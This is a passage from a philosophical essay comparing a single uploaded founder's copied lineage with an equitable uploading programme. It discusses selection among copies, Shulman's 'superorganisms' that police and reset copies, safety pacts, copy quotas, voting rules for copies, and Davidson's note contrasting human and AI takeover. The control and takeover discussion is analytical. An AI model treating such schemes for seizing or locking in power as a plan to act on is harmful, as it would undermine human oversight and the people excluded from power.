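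Bostrom uses these scenarios to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution leads to better things if left alone. His examples are enough for that, though he does not claim that either scenario will happen. They also describe a threat to the founder. She wants a long and pleasant life, and a copy who would rather work than enjoy herself has an advantage over her. Selection could therefore remove her selfishness as readily as it removed Beth's kindness. The copies who replaced her would be devoted to the growth of the lineage, which would not help the animal or give the founder any pleasure.

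### Copies that act as one

Competition could instead produce groups of copies that hardly compete among themselves. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if they are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Most of the advantage comes from being able to delete copies who do not object. Copies who cared about their own survival would try to escape. A superorganism can save a worker's state when she is most alert, start a copy from that state whenever a short job comes up, and delete the copy before she tires. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach a million copies, each in a different way, keep the best pupil as the model for the next generation, and delete the others.

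The same method keeps values fixed. The group tests a saved copy exhaustively, stages situations to see what she does, and examines her software for signs of disloyalty. Once it trusts her, it can run any number of copies from that state and replace each one before experience changes her. These copies can serve as police, with up to one officer for every other resident. They could forbid unauthorised copying or editing, which would stop both value drift and competition within the group. Shulman notes that they could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

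Identical values are not enough to form such a group. A commenter under Hanson's reply to Shulman observes that copies who all put the individual first would gain little from sharing that belief. This applies to the founder's copies if each cares only about her own running self. But the founder has a selfish reason to edit her motives before the scan so that her copies will care about one another. Shulman also expects someone who cares only about her own future selves to want this.

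Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that shared values help but doubts that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks on a large scale. Firms and teams achieve a good deal of loyalty, but nations achieve much less. Hanson also doubts that a mind's values are stored in a small file that could be copied without affecting the rest of the mind. As copies adapt to different work, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. A group that always restarts from one trusted state also loses much of what its members learn, because there may be no way to merge a thousand specialists back into one mind. He thinks property and contracts would deliver most of the same gains. For example, a mind could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for it.

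These objections are strong where superorganisms have to compete, because a rival that kept learning might overtake one that kept starting again. The founder's lineage has no rivals, so it can be inefficient without being overtaken. If she cares more about keeping control than about progress, she could run the same trusted police for millions of years despite the inefficiency.

### Safeguards that also prevent reflection

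Suppose the founder does this and restarts her police every week from a copy saved just after the scan. After ten thousand years of thought, Ada decides that the animal's pain matters and begins using resources to relieve it. The officer who examines her still has the founder's original values and finds that Ada no longer shares them. To the officer, this looks the same as damage, so he restores Ada from a backup. Ada could explain her reasons, but the officer has only a week to follow an argument that took her ten thousand years, and next week's officer will not remember it.

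Without the police, Ada keeps her new concern, but her line grows more slowly than those of copies who do not share it, and within a few thousand rounds hardly anyone has it. Strong safeguards can therefore keep the lineage selfish forever, while under weak ones its values become whatever copying favours. Reflection can lastingly change the lineage's values only if something protects the new values from selection without also protecting the founder's original opinions from reflection.

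One proposal is to make every edit slow and reversible. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an upload lets someone she trusts undo any change her earlier self would not have approved of. That person could be a copy of herself, who watches the process and has a fixed time to reverse it. Safety pacts are a good defence against accidents, such as the loss of friendships after boredom was dulled. They do not help a selfish founder become kind, because her overseer starts with her standards.

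A commenter under *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* says an upload should replace small parts of herself one at a time, leave an earlier version behind to judge the result, and stay honest with that version about what she has become. A very old version could advise a more recent one, who would keep the power to undo changes. The commenter thinks some version must also be free to rewrite the whole arrangement, because otherwise it would eventually become "a stupid broken formality." But then the arrangement can't protect anything permanently. If each overseer accepts a successor who keeps 99% of her outlook, about half of the original outlook is left after 69 steps. And if, as Armstrong fears, long thought changes the thinker, an overseer who listens long enough to understand the new Ada may no longer be an independent check on her.

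The post is more hopeful that people would keep their values as they became more capable. It argues that people can observe their own minds from within, and that those who understood their minds better could notice and correct unwanted changes, whereas the makers of an AI system cannot easily see what training has done to it. The evidence that people would keep their values is thin. The post admits that most people today hardly try to keep their values steady and do badly when newly powerful. It has no good answer yet for how to raise intelligence greatly while preserving introspection, and no tools for traps that are hard to predict. The commenter raises the further problem that as a generally kind mind grows, its concern could shift from the people who already exist to new ones it could create in their place. The commenter would rather trust somebody with a record of keeping promises even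 when it was to their disadvantage. In reply, the author doubts that a mind grown from kindness would kill people for their materials.

If the post is right, greater capability would make the founder's selfishness more stable. Stability is good mainly when the person starts with good values, so the post recommends choosing people with long records of helping others. It also recommends enhancing them in groups, so that one person's quirks or loneliness don't set the direction. A group of the founder's copies would be less lonely, but they would all have the same quirks.

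The founder could also compare isolated branches of the lineage. If ninety branches out of a hundred had come to care about animals, random drift would be an unlikely explanation. But selection could also push all the branches the same way, as could a weakness that every copy inherited from the founder's brain. To rule out selection among copies, someone would have to be able to limit copying so that no outlook spread by being copied more than others, for example by giving every original copy exactly one successor.

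Bostrom thinks only a "singleton" could control selection in the long run. This is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which might be a democracy, a dictatorship or a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. A smaller power that protected leisure or kindness at home would fall behind neighbours that did not. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could tax the most ruthlessly efficient ways of living and subsidise the ones people value. Bostrom adds that it could allow experiments and step in later if one went badly, but he accepts that it could also become a permanent and oppressive regime.

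Simple rules could limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine humans who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think societies would soon restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child's needs beforehand, or by limiting the number of permits. Similar rules could apply to uploads. If every copy were allowed exactly one successor, the line with the stronger wish for copies would never get its 1% advantage, and Beth's line could spend what it liked on animals without shrinking.

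A quota on copies seems the most promising way out of the difficulty, because it controls how many copies hold a view without controlling which views they hold. It still requires some lock-in, because somebody has to enforce the quota for millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one way to make a settlement last is to create a large majority of minds who want to uphold it. But fixing one rule about numbers leaves far more room for change than fixing everything the founder wants. Even under a strict quota, copies who were good at winning office or persuading others could still spread their values.

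A selfish founder has good reason to adopt the quota, since unlimited copying would eventually use up the resources she needs for a long and pleasant life. But she has no selfish reason to leave her copies free to become kinder, and the police who count the copies could also inspect the copies' values.

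## Whether one person's copies and an equitable programme would build the same civilisation

Suppose the quota on copies holds, the police count the copies without inspecting their opinions, and after a million years most of the founder's lineage cares about animals and strangers. This altruistic lineage could still build a very different civilisation from the equitable programme's, and how much the differences matter depends on what one compares.

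### Three meanings of "the same"

Two civilisations might have the same final values, use their resources the same way, or be equally good according to a particular moral view. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

In the earlier model of stars, the same values produced two very different civilisations. A single owner who placed a small weight on other people's good gave away nearly all her stars, while ten billion people with exactly the same preferences but no binding agreement gave away none. Anyone who thinks the recipients' welfare matters would consider the single owner's civilisation far better.

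The two civilisations could use their resources in the same way for different reasons. Suppose both set aside a tenth of their stars as reserves where animals live in comfort. Members of the equitable programme do this because they think the animals' lives matter, while the founder's copies do it because they enjoy watching wildlife and healthy animals look nicer. Someone who judges societies partly by their motives would still prefer the equitable programme.

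One civilisation might devote itself to sport and the other to contemplation, with the members of each thinking the other was wasting its resources. If both contained the same amount of happiness, a utilitarian who cared only about the total would call them equally good.

Most arguments for convergence are about final values, but the animal's life depends on what the copies do with their resources. Anyone who says a single founder would be "just as good" has to explain by what standard, since the athletes and the contemplatives would both disagree with the utilitarian about what is good.

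### A founder who would consult everybody

In a footnote to *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares compares working out what he alone would want after ideal reflection, and acting on that, with doing the same for all of humanity. He guesses that there would be no difference, or at most a minor one. He cares about fairness and about humanity's ability to choose its own future, so he thinks his idealised self would probably decide to ask everyone.

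This argument holds even if people's values do not converge. Soares could disagree with the rest of humanity about God, music and family life and still get humanity's answer, because he would let humanity decide. He only has to care about fairness now and keep caring about it as he reflects.

The founder doesn't care about fairness, so her reflection has no such starting point. Her idealised self might simply ask for better hardware.

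Some of what Soares and his commenters say might still apply to a selfish founder. Soares thinks most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. The founder could agree and leave her future selves free to change their minds, but that gives her no reason to consult anyone else. One commenter observes that people's "amoral" preferences are mostly about their own lives, not about how matter is arranged across the universe, which is big enough for people to live in very different ways. So the founder may not mind what others do with the stars she doesn't want. But as the discussion of satiation showed, she may want all of them, and if she doesn't, she still needs at least a slight reason to give the rest away.

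She might also consult others out of self-interest. A critic in the same comment thread notes that game-theoretic arguments for cooperation give too much weight to the preferences of the powerful. A founder who listened only to people who could help or harm her would listen to nobody outside her lineage, since outsiders in the thought experiment have nothing to bargain with.

Even a fair-minded founder would have to decide how to consult everyone. The critic argues that no procedure is neutral, because whoever picks one relies on their own values. A defender of Soares expects few arbitrary choices to matter for the most important moral questions. The defender guesses, for example, that extrapolating the wishes of only the people whose names start with a vowel would give about the same result as extrapolating everyone's.

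That guess seems reasonable, since a great many people have such names and they hold nearly every outlook. But it supports sampling a large and varied group, not a single person. It also doesn't settle who belongs in the full group, because any sample of human names leaves out animals and minds that nobody has made yet.

### How the founder came to be alone

We have assumed so far that the founder is mostly indifferent to others, but her character would probably depend on how she came to be the only person with copies. A lottery could pick anyone, whereas someone who had to push everyone else aside is unlikely to be typical.

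In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough, Davidson (2025) says that people vary massively in how moral they are. He thinks a person who used AI to take over the world would probably be self-obsessed and have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative outlook). He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to do terrible things out of sadism or revenge.

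This kind of selection can be very strong. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred is ruthless, and that ruthless people are fifty times as likely as others to become sole founder by force. About a third of such founders would then be ruthless. If ruthless people were a thousand times as likely to succeed, more than nine in ten would be.

Davidson also gives reasons for caution. Whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law and other people's property and freedom, and only partly on their long-run goals, so a person might seize power to carry out a generous plan. He also notes that people with dark triad traits often behave badly because they gain from it. A ruler with very advanced technology and no shortage of anything has less to gain from mistreating others, so she might behave better once her position was secure.

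But security also removes reasons for kindness. Conquerors have often treated their allies well because they needed them. A founder whose copies can do every job needs no allies, and she can get company from her copies or from new minds made to suit her. She might keep other humans around for their love or admiration. But some rulers have preferred to be feared, and people who admire their ruler do not always live well.

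*3 uploading* disputes the idea that dictators would settle for virtual palaces with virtual food and servants, because people also want security, the adulation of the masses and the power to make others live as they think right. That last wish would lead them to interfere in everyone else's worlds. The post adds that dictators rarely retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. The founder has no enemies who can hurt her, so that reason to keep power should disappear, but she might still want to run other people's lives.

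A human ruler on Earth grows old, and advisers or grief may change her mind, so the world may recover more easily from a bad human ruler than from a machine with fixed goals. Uploading removes much of this advantage, because a founder who can restore herself from backups need never die, and she can delete any adviser who starts to persuade her.

One could instead choose the first uploads for their kindness and skill at philosophy. This would avoid the worst founders, but other people could fairly object that the group did not represent them. For example, good philosophers are more likely than most people to be atheists, so they might dismiss religious ways of life that billions of people value. The experiments on power also give some reason to fear that good people would behave worse once they had power.

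This plan could also fail because careful thought might lead kind people to selfishness. Suppose a generous copy concludes that her concern for strangers is left over from her ancestors' need for allies, while her concern for her own pain needs no explanation. She might then stop caring about strangers and care only about herself. If most people would reason this way, the two programmes could well converge on self-interest.

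The two programmes would probably still produce different institutions. Ten billion selfish people with equal shares would have to bargain with each other, and each would keep something for herself. In the single-founder programme, nearly all of those people would be outsiders with nothing to offer. The equitable programme would therefore treat most humans better even if it contained no altruists, though the animal would be no better off.

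### What a society of copies lacks

Even a kind founder would be only one person, and all her copies would start with the same gaps in experience. Suppose she had never been seriously ill or had to depend on anyone. A thousand copies of her could discuss the care of the sick for a century without any of them remembering what it was like to be helpless.

Statisticians have a simple way to show how much shared errors reduce the value of many opinions. Suppose *n* people each estimate how much the animal's pain matters, and all are equally prone to error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging the *n* estimates is then as reliable as averaging

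*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

completely independent ones. If *r* is 0.8 for the founder's copies, a thousand of them are worth about 1.25 independent judges, and a million are worth hardly any more. If *r* is 0.1 for people from different families and countries, a thousand of them are worth about ten judges.

The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that moral facts exist. If they do, the founder's lineage is more likely than the equitable programme to miss them. If they don't, the lineage's conclusions aren't errors, but they will still lean towards one person's temperament, while the equitable programme's will reflect a mixture of temperaments.

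Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that a mind can get very far by working on itself. He argues mainly against the idea that an AI could become almost all-knowing by rewriting its own programs, but he thinks the same holds for humans. Reflection helps people correct mistakes and understand things more deeply, but with diminishing returns. He thinks too much self-absorption is counterproductive and can become pathological, because people need to test their ideas against the world and get new information from it.

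The founder's copies can get new information by building telescopes, studying animals and talking to anyone who is still alive, so Heylighen's argument would apply fully only if they isolated themselves. He also accepts that extra computing power helps greatly with well-defined problems such as proving theorems. If ethics is like mathematics, the copies might make a lot of progress just by thinking. If it depends more on knowing what other lives are like, they would need to pay attention to outsiders, which a selfish lineage may not do.

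Heylighen thinks conflicting values are useful even within a single mind. When people are hungry they eat freely, and when they are less hungry they remember that they want to lose weight. Each motive keeps them from taking the other to an extreme. People with different values can also restrain each other, as when a cautious business partner talks a reckless one out of a loan. The copies start with only the founder's mix of motives, so if she never felt much sympathy, they are unlikely to supply it.

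Excluded people have also corrected societies by making trouble, as the enslaved rebels in Jamaica did. One commenter on *3 uploading* suggests that advanced societies have to become more equal because a few angry people with technical skills can do enormous damage. Another replies that this may not hold for uploads, since whoever runs the computers can switch off troublemakers or copy them less often. The founder's lineage would be especially safe from protest, so it would seldom have to listen to people it had wronged. The equitable programme includes many of those people from the start and gives them votes.

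The founder could try to make up for all this. Her copies will diverge anyway, and she could speed this up by sending some to live as farmers, others as nurses and others as monks. Some could edit themselves to be more anxious or more sympathetic. The lineage could also read everything humans ever wrote and simulate critics who disagreed with it about everything. These changes lower *r* in the formula. If *r* fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the copies would be as useful to each other as strangers.

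Given millions of years, this could probably work, but a selfish founder might not let it. She has good reason to want varied opinions about whether a reactor is safe, because a mistake could kill her, but much less reason to want a critic who says she should give away her stars. If a simulated critic began to win the argument, she could stop the simulation.

A convincing critic may also have to be a conscious person. If so, the lineage would have created someone with interests of her own, who could reasonably ask for a share of the stars. If the founder made ten billion such people, with the full range of human values, and gave them equal shares and votes, she would have built something very similar to the equitable programme, but it is hard to imagine her doing that while she was still selfish.

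### People the founder left behind

Even if both programmes end up with the same values and use every star the same way, the people the founder did not upload may still have died.

How many people died before the copies came to care about them would depend heavily on how fast the lineage ran. About 60 million people now die each year, so if the lineage's million years took one year of outside time, nearly everyone else would survive until then. If they took a thousand years, nobody alive at the start would benefit unless other technology had kept them alive.

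A reformed lineage could give stars to the descendants of those people, but it could revive the dead only if the founder had their brains preserved at the start and the preservation worked. She could easily have afforded to do this in case she later changed her mind, but she would have needed to care slightly about them already, or at least about what her kinder successors would want.

The equitable programme would also lose people, because some would die waiting for a scan and others would refuse one. But it would offer everyone a scan as soon as it could, and those who refused would have made their own choice. Someone who thinks people have a right to that offer will regard the founder's programme as worse even if the final results are identical.

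Soares seems to have some sympathy for this, since he calls it morally imperative in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* that a small part of humanity should not directly decide how the future goes. A commenter disagrees and says the goal should be good decisions, whether a small or a large group makes them. The commenter could say that a founder who chooses alone does nothing wrong if everybody else would have made exactly the same choices. That is hard to accept in ordinary politics, where officials who turn a man away from a polling station wrong him even if his candidate wins.

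### Many lives that are much alike

The founder's lineage may also contain much less variety than the equitable programme. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether this would make a civilisation less valuable. He imagines several 21-year-olds, one of them called Alice, who are about to die of a disease that has spared their brains. Researchers have just enough time to scan them, and could then give *N* different people one emulated life each or give Alice *N* identical lives. Each emulation is sealed off from the world and from the others, so no Alice ever learns about the rest. All the lives would be equally good.

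If each life has value *V*, *N* copies of Alice and *N* different people both have a total value of *NV*. Copying one scan takes fewer resources than scanning *N* brains, so somebody who only adds up the value of lives should choose the copies of Alice. Kent finds this hard to accept and describes two alternatives. "Replication futility" is the view that repeating Alice's life adds no value. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker view that *N* repeats are worth less than *N* different lives.

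Futility is easier to believe if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information. One could regard every wire in a computer as several thinner wires lying side by side, and it would be odd if this turned one mind into several. Kent's case for inferiority relies more on intuition. A universe with a billion identical Alices seems to him less interesting, and less good to have created, than one with a billion different people. He also suggests that it may be unjust to give Alice *N* lives when *N* people could have had one each.

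He admits that the usual explanation for diminishing value does not apply. People enjoy the eleventh orange less than the first because they get tired of oranges, but nobody in his example can get tired of Alices. If each repeat were nevertheless worth a fraction *k* of the one before, the total would be

*V*(1 − *k*<sup>*N*</sup>)/(1 − *k*).

If *k* is one half, even a trillion Alices would be worth less than two different people. If *k* is 0.99, a thousand Alices would be worth about a hundred different people. Nobody knows whether there is a right value of *k*, or how to choose it.

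Small differences between copies would not help much. If one Alice briefly saw a patch of red in a slightly different shade, her life would hardly become a new one. Kent concludes that whatever holds for identical lives should nearly hold for very similar ones. But he has no measure of how similar two lives are, and he warns that people could use such a measure to belittle groups they disliked. He suggests treating any two humans now alive as infinitely different for practical purposes.

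Unlike Alice's copies, the founder's are not sealed off, and after a thousand years Ada and Beth will have lived very different lives. The argument is much stronger against a lineage that prevents change. For example, police officers who restart every week from the same saved copy would live through nearly the same week for millions of years. A founder who wanted as many blissful copies of herself as possible might also find the most pleasant life and run it everywhere.

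The complaint about justice depends on whether copies such as Ada and Beth are still the founder. If they are, one person has received a thousand lives. If they have become different people, each has received one life, and the only injustice is to the people the founder left out.

A founder could go further and surround each happy copy with companions who seemed human but felt nothing, because simulating them might take less computing power. Someone who cared only about total happiness should welcome this if it produced the most happiness per star. Many people would be appalled, perhaps because one person had taken everything. But suppose everyone alive received a world of this kind, so that they all kept their share but never met another conscious person again. If that still seems like a loss, unfairness isn't the whole problem, and variety or real company must matter too. The equitable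 programme could also end this way if enough people freely chose private worlds.

### Counting people who can copy themselves

The equitable programme has to decide who counts as a person with an equal say, a problem the single-founder programme avoids. Suppose it uploads ten billion people and gives every upload one vote. Before the first election, one man makes a trillion copies of himself. He and his copies now hold about 99% of the votes, so he has legally turned it into a single-founder programme. He could do much the same to a machine that gave equal weight to the extrapolated wishes of every existing mind.

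The rule in *3 uploading* would prevent this by giving all copies of one human a single vote to share. The original human shares it too if she survives the scan. The copies then need a rule for dividing the vote. If two copies, Ada and Beth, decide by simple majority, Ada can outvote Beth by making nine more copies of herself. They could instead split a copy's share whenever she copies herself, so that Ada's ten selves share Ada's half and Beth keeps hers. But a copy whose share had been halved ten times would have only 1/1,024 of a vote, even though she thinks and suffers as much as anyone and did not choose her ancestry.

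Any voting rule must either let people gain votes by copying themselves or give some minds less say than others. A quota on copies would make the inequality smaller.

Sharing a vote can also make copies dangerous to each other. If Ada and Beth each hold half a vote, and the survivor inherits the other's half, Ada can double her influence by getting Beth deleted. The programme could cancel Beth's half instead, but Ada would still have silenced an opponent.

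The post also proposes that copies share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, which is much harder to defend. If somebody torments one of Ada's thousand copies, that copy's pain is no less bad because 999 others exist, especially once they have diverged. It would be better to divide votes and starting resources among the copies but protect every copy fully from harm. However, if the programme's protection included free hardware forever for every copy, people could again gain resources by copying themselves.

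Counting original humans also leaves out anyone who never was one. Two uploads might create a child by combining parts of their minds, or someone might design a new mind from scratch. After a million years, most people could have been created in these ways. If they couldn't vote, the ten billion original lineages would rule over them, much as the founder's lineage rules over outsiders.

Equal votes may not keep power equal. *3 uploading* warns that uploads would race to improve themselves, and that a person who had raised her IQ to 1,000 would be helpless against someone with Stalin's morals who had reached 10,000. It proposes a superintelligent legal system that is at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload and cares only about the people it serves. It predicts a winner-takes-all contest without such a system. If Davidson is right about the sort of person who seizes power, the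 winner could easily be worse than a founder picked by lottery.
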